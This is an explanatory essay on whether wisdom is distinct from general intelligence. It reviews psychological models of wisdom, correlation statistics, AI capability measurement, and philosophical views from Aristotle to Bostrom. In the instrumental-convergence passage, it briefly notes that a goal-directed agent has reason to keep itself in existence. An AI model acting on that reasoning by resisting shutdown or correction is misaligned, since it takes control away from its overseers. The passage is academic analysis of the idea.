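# Whether wisdom is separable from general intelligence in humans and AI

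## What wisdom, intelligence and "separable" mean

Wisdom, in the ordinary sense, is good judgment about hard questions of how to live and act. General intelligence is the broad mental ability that intelligence tests aim to measure. Psychologists began to study wisdom in earnest around 1980 and soon asked how it differs from intelligence. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about machines. The question is whether wisdom is a separate capacity or comes with general intelligence.

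A letter to the advice columnist Abigail Van Buren illustrates why someone would think wisdom is separable from intelligence. A woman wrote that her husband plays his favorite political news clips to visiting friends, who are too polite to object. She has asked him to stop, but he refuses, and she wants to know how to persuade him. In *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, the psychologists Grossmann and Brienza (2018) imagine what an intelligent but self-focused person might do in her place. She looks for the best evidence for her own side, perhaps listing every evening he has spoiled, and her intelligence helps her make the list long. The husband feels threatened, and may then turn to friends who share his politics or start a list of his own grievances.

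To respond more wisely, she would begin with what she does not know, such as why the clips matter so much to him. She would consider that the habit may fade after the election, and look for an arrangement that suits both him and the guests. The example is hypothetical, and Grossmann and Brienza grant that an intelligent person could just as well take the wiser path, so it is not evidence of how often cleverness and good judgment diverge. It illustrates one way they could diverge, which is that a person may argue skillfully for something they were unwise to argue for.

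### Correlation, g, and two kinds of intelligence

Much of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measurements go together across a group. To compute it, a researcher expresses each person's two measurements as distances above or below the group average, in units of each measurement's standard deviation (its typical spread). She then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and +1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

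Height and weight, for example, had a correlation of 0.46 at age 43 among British men born in 1946 (Johnson, Norris and colleagues, 2020, *Differences in the relationship of weight to height, and thus the meaning*). If the relationship is a straight line, a man one standard deviation (6.6 cm) taller than average would weigh about 5.6 kg more than average. Squaring the correlation gives r², the proportion of the variance in one measurement that the other accounts for, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here r² is about 0.21, so height accounts for roughly 21% of the variance in weight. The standard deviation of weight was 12.1 kg among all the men, and would still be about 10.7 kg among men of identical height.

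Trafimow (2015) observes in *The intelligibility of r or r2 as an effect size statistic* that researchers differ over whether to report the size of a relation as a correlation (r) or as its square (r2), the share of variance explained. The choice affects how strong the relation seems. A correlation of 0.30 sounds respectable, but the same finding sounds very small when reported as 9% of the variance.

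In 1904 Charles Spearman discovered that scores on cognitive tests all correlate positively, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look different. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind these correlations. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), g accounts for about 40% of the variance in scores when people of widely varying ability take a diverse set of tests. It can account for this much even though correlations between single tests average only about 0.30, a figure from more than 460 datasets that appears in *Pathfinder*, a paper on a game-like intelligence test. In an idealized case where k tests all correlate with one another at r, the strongest common component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. For seven tests and r = 0.30, that is 2.8/7, or 40%.

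No one knows what produces g. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson worked out how the same pattern of positive correlations could arise without a single underlying ability, and Deary and colleagues treat g as a replicable statistical finding whose meaning is unsettled. But g is not just a product of the tests chosen, since two quite different sets of tests rank people in much the same order.

Two abilities narrower than g recur throughout the research on wisdom. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. A standard test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the rule behind an abstract pattern. Crystallized intelligence is learned knowledge and verbal ability, which vocabulary and general-knowledge tests measure. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual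 Engagement with Intelligence*, place both one level below g in the model behind most current intelligence tests, while noting that some critics would rather divide verbal from non-verbal ability. Wisdom might draw heavily on crystallized intelligence and only lightly on fluid intelligence, so researchers may get different answers depending on which one they compare with wisdom.

### A working definition of wisdom

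*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of wise acts. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a much more junior colleague because she recognizes that the colleague knows more about a patient's history. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what might have caused it. Most people would call these acts wise, but would not use the word for solving a tricky integral. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of problem. Daphne and Ron face "intractable" problems, in which values may conflict without a common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation lies far outside past experience. Grossmann and Brienza similarly distinguish well-structured problems, where the solver knows every quantity that matters, from ill-structured ones, where other people's interests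 clash and even the goal may be unclear.

Defining wisdom as "good judgment about hard questions of life and action" covers these cases and most theories. Wise reasoning is a narrower term for a set of thinking strategies: intellectual humility, recognizing uncertainty and change, taking other perspectives, and seeking compromise. Several of these are forms of metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including knowing what one does not know. Daphne goes to her colleague because of her metacognition.

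Theories disagree on whether moral aims belong to wisdom. Ron's foresight would be just as good if his candidate were a scoundrel. Grossmann and Brienza deliberately limit their definition to higher-order thinking, and they caution that findings about it do not apply to wisdom in the full sense. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, describe wise people as working toward a common good, guided by ethical principles, and they include concern for others in what turns knowledge into wise behavior. Definitions also differ on how a wise person reaches a view. *Tentatively against making AIs wise*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively, so reaching a view through a careful twenty-step argument would be a sign of cleverness instead.

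These disputes matter for separability because the more a definition of wisdom adds to reasoning, such as compassion or devotion to the common good, the easier it is to declare wisdom distinct from intelligence before collecting any data.

### Four senses of "separable"

People who argue about whether wisdom is separable from intelligence often mean different things by the word. Four senses need names of their own.

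Two things are *separable in concept* if they have different definitions, so that someone could have one and lack the other without contradiction. Height and weight are an example. Analyzing the definitions settles whether two things are separable in this sense, and test data cannot replace that analysis.

Two traits are *separable across individuals* if the correlation between them is weak, so that a person's standing on one is a poor predictor of their standing on the other. Researchers test this by measuring both traits in many people or AI systems. Height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.46 in the British men, are only partly separable in this sense.

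They are *separable by intervention* if something can change one without changing the other. Experiments are the best evidence for this. An adult who changes his diet, for example, can gain or lose weight while his height stays the same. In the 1946 group, the men's mean weight rose from 70.9 kg at age 20 to 85.4 kg in their early sixties, while their mean height fell only from 176.9 to 174.8 cm, but these figures record ageing, not an experiment with diet.

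They are *separable in development* if growth in one does not by default bring growth in the other. Height and weight are not separable in this sense. Between the ages of 11 and 15, the boys in the same group grew about 21 cm and gained 17.5 kg on average, without any separate effort to make them heavier. For wisdom, the relevant evidence comes from following children, or successive generations of AI systems, as they become more capable.

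Two traits can be distinct by definition, moderately correlated, and able to change separately, yet still develop together. So whether wisdom is separable from intelligence in one of these senses doesn't settle whether it is separable in the others.

Separability in the intervention sense can also hold in only one direction. Eating more can make an adult heavier without making him taller, but it would be hard to make a boy 20 cm taller without adding to his weight. Similarly, some form of practice might make people wiser without changing their intelligence, even if every large gain in intelligence also made them somewhat wiser.

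Wisdom might depend on intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated. Chess players need oxygen to play, but it does not explain who wins a tournament, because they all breathe the same air. Grossmann and Brienza hold that wisdom requires at least a basic level of general knowledge and logic. If everyone in a study is above that level, the correlation could be close to zero even though wisdom depends on intelligence.

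### Language models and capability scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each new token from the text so far. In pretraining, developers train a neural network, a dense web of adjustable connections, to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the result a base model, which has general background knowledge and capabilities. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected feedback and specialized data to shape how it behaves, such as whether it answers a question or merely continues the text. A model's scale is its size and the amount of data and computing power that go into it. Most of the improvement from one model to the next used to come from larger scale in pretraining.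 Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. "More capable" can therefore mean that developers enlarged a model, trained it differently after pretraining, or let it work longer on each answer, and there is no reason to assume that all of these affect judgment equally.

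Developers and outside researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A general capability score combines many benchmark results into one number. Epoch AI, a research organization, computes its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. Models can be compared even if they were not all tested on the same ones. If several models are tested on both benchmark X and benchmark Y and score worse on Y, then Y is harder. Accounting for that difference allows a model tested only on X to be compared with one tested only on Y. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together on a single numerical scale.

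The score resembles g, and researchers also look for a general capability factor, the common factor behind language models' scores on many benchmarks. But Deary and colleagues stress that the layered structure with g at the top emerges from people's test scores and is not imposed on them, whereas Epoch AI's index puts everything on one scale by choice. The index measures where a model falls on that scale and cannot by itself reveal an ability that the scale doesn't measure.

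### The by-product view and the separate-capacity view

On the by-product view, enough general capability brings wisdom without separate effort. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a version of this view in a 2019 essay on fears about AI, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He considers a supposedly brilliant machine that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town because nobody mentioned the people living there. Pinker thinks the scenario refutes itself, because a machine that blundered so badly would not be brilliant. He argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is not an add-on to intelligence" but is intelligence itself, as is the ability to grasp what a speaker intends.

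Pinker's argument in that passage extends readily to wisdom, though he does not mention it. To judge a hard case well, a person has to foresee consequences, understand the people involved, weigh evidence and notice the gaps in her own knowledge. These are all cognitive tasks, so a mind that improves at cognitive work in general should improve at them too, and one that did not would be less intelligent than its test scores suggested. Pinker does separate goals from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." His argument therefore covers judgment about how to pursue and balance aims, but it does not imply that an intelligent mind will have good ones.

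The separate-capacity view holds that wisdom is a capacity of its own, which can lag behind intelligence and may need to be cultivated for its own sake. Johnson and colleagues begin from the claim that AI has become smarter while "its wisdom has not kept pace". When *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published their paper in 2026, co-lead author Samuel Johnson put it more bluntly in Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, saying that nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if that toddler were the smartest person in the world. Johnson and colleagues argue that more analysis does not solve the intractable problems described above, because sound rules of thumb give opposite advice. Daphne, for example, could follow "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts". Choosing the rule that fits the case is a metacognitive skill. AI training usually rewards the output and not the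 reasoning behind it, so a system's answers may please human judges for the wrong reasons while the system remains poor at choosing between strategies.

Supporters of a separate capacity mean different things by "separable". Grossmann and Brienza claim only that general thinking ability does not *necessarily* turn into sensitivity to context. *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, from AI Impacts, claims that developers could pursue wisdom in AI with less of a side effect on general capability. An article in the University of Chicago Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News* is about values more than reasoning, and claims that human values "do not emerge automatically from intelligence or scale". None of these claims requires that a mind could be wise without any intelligence.

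## Psychological models of wisdom and whether each reduces it to intelligence

Whether wisdom reduces to intelligence depends partly on what counts as wisdom, and psychologists disagree about that. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, observe that there have been almost as many definitions as research teams. A simple way to compare the definitions is to see how much of each is left after removing everything that quick reasoning, a large vocabulary and general knowledge could explain.

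Removing intelligence from the Berlin model, which treats wisdom as expert knowledge about life, leaves little of the model. It leaves more of Grossmann's wise reasoning, and more still of Sternberg's balance theory, the "common model" that a task force of researchers agreed on in 2019, and Glück and Weststrate's integrative model. Ardelt's three-dimensional model, which treats wisdom as a set of personality traits, loses the least. This ranking is a judgment about definitions and scoring rules, so it bears only on whether wisdom is conceptually separable from intelligence.

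### The Berlin model: expert knowledge about life

In the 1980s, Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to study wisdom as a form of expertise. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) describes a wise person as an expert in the conduct and meaning of life, who knows how lives develop, what people owe one another and the limits of what he or she knows.

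The Berlin group uses a performance measure, in which raters score a person's answers to a dilemma. In the *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994), participants first practice thinking aloud while they multiply 24 by 36 and name 20 animals. They then talk through a fictitious person's problem. In one, Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just opened her own business when she learns that her son has two small children to care for. She could give up the business and live with him, or help him pay for child care.

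Trained raters read the transcript and score it from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria:

- factual knowledge about life, such as how people usually develop and which social norms apply
- procedural knowledge, such as how to give advice or weigh one goal against another
- life-span contextualism, or attention to a person's age, circumstances, culture and historical period
- value relativism, or recognition that other people hold other values
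- recognition and management of uncertainty

In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) assigned two raters to each criterion, and a score of 7 meant that the answer was very close to ideal. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each.

A definition like this makes overlap with crystallized intelligence likely, because both consist largely of learned knowledge. Baltes and Staudinger treat wisdom as a prime example of the "pragmatics" of the mind, which they contrast with "mechanics" such as working memory. Years of reading, listening and remembering help people on both a vocabulary test and a Berlin interview, and the interview probably also favors people who talk well.

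In the Berlin model, wisdom differs from intelligence mainly in its subject matter. A person can know a great deal about tax law and very little about grief. In a 2026 symposium with Glück and Ferrari, the psychologist Robert Sternberg recalls advising one of his first graduate students to take the most prestigious job available instead of the one that fit best. The student ended up a misfit there. Sternberg, then in his late twenties, did not realize how little he knew about careers. He argues that there is no general wisdom comparable to g, because wisdom depends so heavily on knowledge of the matter at hand.

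That is a good reason not to equate Berlin wisdom with g. It is a weaker reason to reject a more modest reduction, in which wisdom is simply what intelligent people acquire when they apply their minds to life rather than to a specialist field such as tax law. Little evidence exists to settle this question. Glück and Weststrate report, with some surprise, that no study had tested whether people who know more about life are wiser.

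Baltes and Staudinger hold that wisdom involves both knowledge and a motive to serve the good of oneself and others. They assumed that people who scored high on the five criteria would have this motive, and did not score it separately. By 2000 they were considering whether to add it as a further criterion. The Berlin scoring is therefore easier to reduce to intelligence than the Berlin theory is.

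### Wise reasoning: how people think about conflicts

Igor Grossmann and his colleagues built on the Berlin model but focused on how people reason instead of what they know. In their performance measure, participants read a newspaper article about a conflict in society or a letter to an advice column, then describe how they expect the conflict to unfold and why. Dong and colleagues list the six dimensions on which trained coders rate the answers. Four are the strategies that define wise reasoning: perspective-taking, attention to change, compromise and awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. The other two are flexibility, which means considering several outcomes instead of applying one rule rigidly, and whether the person expects or values an eventual resolution. In a related self-report measure, people rate themselves on 21 items about a recent conflict in their own lives.

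Intelligence should make it easier to trace several possible outcomes or reconstruct an opponent's view, but it does not supply the habit of doing so. A lawyer may reconstruct the other side's case very well when she prepares for trial, yet never try to in a quarrel with her sister. Coders who rated her reasoning from her accounts of the two disputes would give her very different scores, though her intelligence test score would be the same for both. Because people who can reason this way often may not do it, wise reasoning is somewhat harder to reduce to intelligence than expert knowledge is.

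### One answer, scored twice

In a standard Berlin task, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants have to say what one could consider and do. Suppose that someone gives the following answer, which is invented for illustration:

"Most fifteen-year-olds would do better to wait, and the law may not allow her to marry anyway. But I'd want to know why she is in a hurry. She could be pregnant, or desperate to get away from home, or her family may think it normal for girls to marry young. Someone she trusts should ask her before anyone says no. I can't tell what is right for her without knowing more."

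| Part of the answer | Berlin criterion | Wise reasoning dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Most people should wait, and the law may forbid it | Factual knowledge | None |
| She may be pregnant or desperate to leave home | Life-span contextualism | Others' perspectives |
| Her family may think early marriage normal | Value relativism | Others' perspectives |
| Someone she trusts should ask her first | Procedural knowledge | None |
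| "I can't tell" without knowing more | Uncertainty | Limits of knowledge |

Berlin raters would find something to credit under all five criteria, but the answer would probably not score above 5 on every criterion because it gives each point only a sentence or so. Coders of wise reasoning would find clear material for only two of their six dimensions. The speaker does not mention that the girl may feel differently in a year, describe alternative outcomes or propose a compromise.

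Suppose the speaker adds that the couple could get engaged and decide again at eighteen, when they may or may not still want to marry. The wise reasoning score would rise sharply, because that one sentence covers change, compromise and more than one outcome. The Berlin score would rise less, because the raters had already credited the speaker with practical strategies and a sense of uncertainty. The measures differ partly because Grossmann's participants have to predict how a conflict will unfold, which encourages them to talk about change and compromise, while the Berlin interviewer asks for no prediction.

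Unlike an intelligence test, neither method has an answer key. Someone who says only that fifteen is too young would score low on both, even though the advice may well be right. Neither method requires the speaker to care about the girl, so a well-read cynic could give the same answer as someone who does care and get the same score.

### Adding a moral aim: the balance theory and the common model

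The cynic would not qualify as wise under Sternberg's balance theory, which defines wisdom as the use of tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. Tacit knowledge is what a person needs to know but nobody explicitly teaches, such as how a company really works. Glück and Weststrate explain that finding a wise solution means balancing a person's own interests against those of other people and the wider world, balancing the long term against the short, and choosing whether to adapt to a situation, change it or leave it. The theory focuses more on the solution than on the reasoning that led to it.

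A negotiator who brilliantly balances everyone's interests in order to enrich himself has plenty of practical intelligence, but he is not wise in Sternberg's sense, which also depends on his aim. Intelligence does not explain that aim. Pinker's argument excludes the choice of goals from intelligence, so it does not apply to this part of Sternberg's definition. Sternberg's newer theory, which he outlines in a symposium with colleagues, adds further requirements. It divides wisdom into seven branches named after fields of philosophy, including ethics and aesthetics, and requires a person to carry out the wise action as well as think of it.

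The common model also combines thinking with a moral aim. A task force of wisdom researchers formed in 2019 to reconcile their definitions and published the model in 2020. Dong and colleagues summarize it as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in situations that can affect other people. The reasoning part closely resembles Grossmann's. It includes considering several perspectives, integrating opposing views, adapting to the context and being intellectually humble. The moral part includes aspiring to balance one's own interests with those of others, to pursue the truth, and to recognize a shared humanity with people outside one's own group.

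Ron, the political consultant, could therefore meet the metacognitive part of the common model but fail the moral part if he knowingly worked for a scoundrel. Without the moral part, the model essentially describes wise reasoning, and could be reduced to intelligence just as easily. But neither Dong and colleagues nor Glück and Weststrate list a test built on the common model or the balance theory, so researchers cannot simply compare scores on either with IQ.

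Wisdom researchers do not weigh morality and metacognition quite equally. In a survey that Glück and Weststrate cite, experts rated how important various characteristics are to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge had a mean rating of 8.8, ethical conduct was above 8, and altruism was between 7 and 8.

### The three-dimensional model: wisdom as personality

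Monika Ardelt's model leaves ability out of the definition of wisdom almost entirely. She treats wisdom as a combination of three personality dimensions and measures it with a 39-item self-report questionnaire. The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at things from different perspectives, and the compassionate dimension is sympathy and love for others. Ardelt defines the cognitive dimension, despite its name, as a *desire* to understand life. According to Glück and colleagues, all 14 of its items describe the opposite attitude, such as a preference for not knowing too much about things that cannot change, and people score high by disagreeing.

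Someone of modest intelligence who wants to know the truth could score as high as a genius on the cognitive dimension of Ardelt's model of wisdom. Ardelt also holds that people must experience a truth, not just understand it intellectually, for it to make them wise. A genius who despises other people could not get a top score overall, because a higher score on Raven's matrices cannot make up for missing compassion. By definition, then, wisdom in her model does not fully reduce to intelligence. The same is true of models that require emotion regulation.

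Ardelt's scale also differs from intelligence tests in format, because it relies on self-report, whereas Raven's matrices measure performance. Glück and Weststrate point out that wise people may rate themselves lower because they are more aware of their weaknesses. A weak correlation between Ardelt's scale and IQ could therefore result from the inclusion of compassion in the definition of wisdom, or merely from the difference between self-report and performance.

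### The integrative model: ability and character together

Glück and Weststrate argue that neither cognitive ability nor personality is enough for wise behavior. The three noncognitive components of their model are an exploratory orientation (curiosity and open-mindedness), concern for others, and emotion regulation. The three cognitive components are knowledge of life and oneself, metacognitive capacities, and self-reflection.

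These components work in sequence. In a difficult situation, such as a bitter family dispute, people who are habitually curious, caring and good at managing emotions tend to stay open and calm, while others are more likely to get angry or think only of their own side. People's state of mind then affects how much of their knowledge and metacognitive skill they can use, and therefore how wisely they reason and act.

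In statistical terms, the noncognitive components *moderate* the effect of the cognitive ones, meaning they change how much difference knowledge makes. Roughly, the knowledge a person acts on is her relevant knowledge multiplied by the share of it she can use. In a made-up example, someone with 8 units of knowledge who can use a quarter of it under stress acts on 2 units, while a calmer person with only 4 units who can use three quarters acts on 3. The less knowledgeable person could therefore behave more wisely.

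Glück and Weststrate use the model to explain how an excellent psychotherapist can have a private life in disarray. She has the same knowledge at home as at work, so they attribute the difference to her emotional and motivational state. The explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers have not yet tested some parts of the model directly.

Like Grossmann and Brienza, Glück and Weststrate think that wisdom probably requires a basic level of intelligence. They add that intelligence beyond that level is unlikely to make anyone wiser. Without intelligence, a person might still be kind and calm, but would lack the knowledge and reasoning needed to act wisely. On this model, wisdom depends on intelligence but does not reduce to it. The model falls between the common model and Ardelt's because half of its components are cognitive.

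Glück and Weststrate also map seven earlier models onto their six components. The Berlin model covers only two, knowledge and metacognitive capacities, and both are cognitive. Ardelt's model covers exploratory orientation, concern for others, metacognitive capacities and self-reflection. Only three of the seven models include concern for others, so whether a selfish person can be wise depends heavily on which model a researcher uses.

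The mapping also helps explain why wisdom tests often disagree. Across ten pairs of tests with published correlations, pairs that share more components tend to correlate more strongly (rank correlation 0.78). The Berlin interview and Ardelt's questionnaire, for example, share one component and correlate at only 0.25. However, ten pairs is a small sample, and Glück and Weststrate developed their model partly to explain such low correlations, so the fit is not an independent test of it.

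### Is the answer built into the definition?

A skeptic can object that none of this is a discovery about wisdom, because researchers who include compassion in the definition, or build it from knowledge, have already decided whether wisdom reduces to intelligence. Glück and Weststrate concede that the underlying difficulty is the lack of a clear external criterion for who is wise. Wisdom has no outcome as easy to identify as that of expert firefighting, which researchers can recognize by whether the crew gets the fire under control safely and efficiently, and then work backward to the skills involved.

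The theorists reply that they are not free to define wisdom as they like. Glück and Weststrate check each component against ordinary people's ideas of wisdom, experts' ideas and the available evidence. They also use thought experiments. They think we would not call someone wise who knew a great deal about life but had little concern for others, or someone who cared a great deal but knew little about life. Baltes and Staudinger conclude from studies of everyday language that people distinguish wisdom from social intelligence and creativity, and expect it to involve good intentions. If so, a definition that left out good intentions would describe something other than wisdom.

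Researchers can check the Berlin criteria against nominations, which do not depend on a theorist's definition of wisdom. A panel of nonpsychologists considered 156 public figures and chose 21 as wise. Baltes and Staudinger report that these nominees did at least as well on Berlin tasks as clinical psychologists, who are trained to think about such problems. The Berlin criteria therefore seem to measure something that people outside psychology recognize as wisdom.

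The wisdom that outsiders recognize may still depend on intelligence. Glück and colleagues asked the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate wise people. The 47 nominees who took part had larger vocabularies than the 123 people in the control group but did no better on a test of abstract reasoning. This would fit the idea that wisdom draws mainly on crystallized intelligence, but people may simply nominate those who speak well.

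Even a definition that matches ordinary usage may not describe a single capacity, so a skeptic can still say that wisdom is just intelligence plus kindness plus calm. Glück and Weststrate respond with a study in which people talked about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their own lives. Independent raters scored the transcripts by the criteria of four models, and the ratings correlated at roughly 0.70 to 0.80. The same people's scores on four wisdom tests mostly correlated below 0.30. The qualities that the models emphasize thus appear to go together when people describe real troubles. But an articulate, thoughtful-sounding story might impress every rater whatever the criteria, so crystallized intelligence could explain the high correlations between ratings.

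The tests that leave character out are therefore the most informative about whether wisdom is separable from intelligence across individuals. A weak correlation between IQ and Ardelt's scale, which includes character, would be unsurprising, but a weak correlation between IQ and Berlin or wise reasoning scores would be harder to reconcile with the by-product view, because those scores are supposed to reflect only the quality of people's thinking.

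## Wisdom as effective pursuit of goals with accurate beliefs

The thinnest definition of wisdom leaves character out entirely. On this view, a wise person chooses effective means to her goals, which philosophers call instrumental rationality, and has an accurate model of the world in which she pursues them. It does not matter what the goals are. If the definition is right, a short argument leads from intelligence to wisdom:

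1. An agent is wise if it reliably chooses effective means to its goals and has accurate beliefs about the world.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent has accurate beliefs about the world.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent reliably chooses effective means to its goals.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent is wise.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 1 concerns the meaning of wisdom. Premises 2 and 3 resemble Pinker's claim that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and their plausibility depends on what "intelligent" means. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In that sense, the two premises are nearly true by definition. If intelligence means g, they are claims about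 how people with high test scores think and act, and could turn out to be false.

Much of what philosophers expect of a wise person fits premise 1. In 1989 Robert Nozick listed 15 things a wise person needs to understand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes the list in full. It includes the dangers that threaten a person's goals, what different kinds of people are like, what is not feasible, and when to take a long-term view. These are facts about the world or about means. But the list begins with the most important goals and values of life and also includes the true value of things. Someone could understand everything else on the list without understanding these two.

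### Why a good optimizer would often look wise

The best support for the view is that the habits people associate with wisdom usually help them achieve their goals. Suppose a woman is considering an investment in a friend's restaurant that would gain her $60,000 if it succeeded and lose her $40,000 if it failed. She thinks the chance of success is 60%, so she expects to gain $20,000 on average (0.6 × 60,000 − 0.4 × 40,000). If restaurants like this one succeed only 30% of the time, the investment loses $10,000 on average. She would avoid that loss if she were better calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matched how often she was right.

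Other people's knowledge is valuable for the same reason. With a 30% chance of success, she should stay out. But suppose a retired restaurateur could tell her for certain whether this restaurant would succeed. She would invest in the 30% of cases where he said yes and keep her money otherwise, for an average gain of $18,000. No real adviser is that reliable, so $18,000 is the most the advice could be worth. But she will ask him only if she is humble enough to suspect that he knows something she doesn't.

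None of this depends on what she wants the money for. Bostrom makes a similar point in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent that wants to accomplish something in the future has a reason to stay in existence even if it doesn't value survival itself. Accurate beliefs are also useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different aims have reason to seek them, and to adopt humility and perspective-taking as means.

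The case for compromise is weaker. The woman who wrote to Abigail Van Buren needs her husband's cooperation, so looking for an arrangement that suits him is good strategy. If she could impose her will, she would have no instrumental reason to compromise unless she cared about what he wanted.

### Cleverness and the choice of ends

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. A clever but bad man may calculate correctly, get what he wanted, and so bring a great evil on himself. Practical wisdom requires virtue as well as cleverness, because wickedness makes people misjudge which goals are worth pursuing. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

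Bostrom extends the contrast to all possible minds with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But a machine could be superb at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that such combinations are possible, but he doesn't claim that all of them are equally easy to build. The philosopher Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

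Suppose Vera and Mark each manage the savings of an elderly widow. Each widow has $400,000, will need about $250,000 for her care, and signs whatever her manager puts in front of her. Vera and Mark both know this and are equally good planners. Vera wants her client to live comfortably and leave something to a nephew. Mark wants his client's money for himself. He knows he is unsure about inheritance law, so he consults a lawyer. He imagines how her nephew will see each withdrawal. He settles for $150,000 over five years, because taking more would leave bills unpaid and attract attention.

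Premise 1 implies that both are wise. Most people would call Mark cunning instead, even though he recognizes the limits of his knowledge and considers other people's perspectives. *Wisdom Beyond Rationality* (Fileva and Tresan, 2012) suggests why. A gifted person can use her intelligence to commit fraud, but it seems that nobody can put wisdom to bad use, because good use is part of what the word means.

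Two people with different goals can both be wise. If Vera wanted a quiet life of scholarship and Mark wanted a large family, their shared beliefs and skill could make both of them wise. So the objection to premise 1 requires only that some goals are bad enough, or perhaps pointless enough, to rule out wisdom.

One reply for defenders of the instrumental view is to accept that Mark is wise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply evil person could be wise. He also thinks a man too depressed to want anything except to stay in his room could be wise if he knew how to live well and was deeply knowledgeable in other ways. Whitcomb says he would take such a man's advice to heart. So he doesn't think wisdom requires good aims, but he still thinks it requires knowing how to live well. The sand-counting machine could lack that knowledge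 while pursuing its goal perfectly.

The other reply is that beliefs about value are also beliefs about the world. If the widow's security matters more than Mark's enrichment and he believes otherwise, he has a false belief and fails premise 1. This saves the definition but makes premise 2 harder to defend, because premise 2 now implies that enough intelligence brings moral knowledge. Bostrom argues that it might not. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan impeccably and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

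If wisdom includes having good goals, it is separable from intelligence in concept. Premise 1 is still a plausible account of good judgment about means, which Vera and Mark have equally.

### Sharon Ryan's broader rationality

A theory can also tie wisdom closely to rationality but require more than effective means. Ryan (2012), in *Wisdom, Knowledge and Rationality*, proposes the Deep Rationality Theory, on which a wise person is rational and deeply committed to becoming more so. According to Fileva and Tresan's summary of the theory, a wise person has justified beliefs about a wide variety of academic subjects and about how to live, has very few unjustified beliefs, and is sensitive to her own limitations. She is also committed to improving her beliefs and to living in a way that is practically, emotionally and morally rational. Ryan requires justified beliefs instead of true ones because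 much of what people once took for knowledge has turned out to be false, and requiring truth would mean that Socrates and Confucius were not wise.

Mark would fail Ryan's test because he is not committed to treating others morally. But her theory has trouble when the kinds of rationality conflict. Fileva and Tresan imagine a colonel who believes it would be immoral to obey an order to send his troops up a hill, but is quite sure that disobeying would ruin his career and disgrace his family. Ryan answers that a wise colonel would have justified beliefs about which consideration is more important. Fileva and Tresan object that this answer either introduces a further kind of rationality, which she does not explain, or relies on wisdom to explain wisdom.

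On the instrumental view, the colonel can give each goal a weight and choose the action with the best total, but this doesn't solve the problem because someone has to set the weights. If he gives his career 90% of the weight and his soldiers' lives 10%, he can follow the procedure perfectly and still choose badly.

### Knowing when to stop thinking

Real agents have limited time, so they must decide how long to deliberate. Suppose a man has a week to answer a job offer. Another evening of research might improve his decision, but it would use up the evening. He could estimate whether the research is worth it, but that also takes time, as does deciding how careful the estimate should be. At some point he has to stop without having calculated that he should. Aristotle observed that one man may reach by long deliberation what another reaches quickly, and he counted the right time as part of deliberating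 well.

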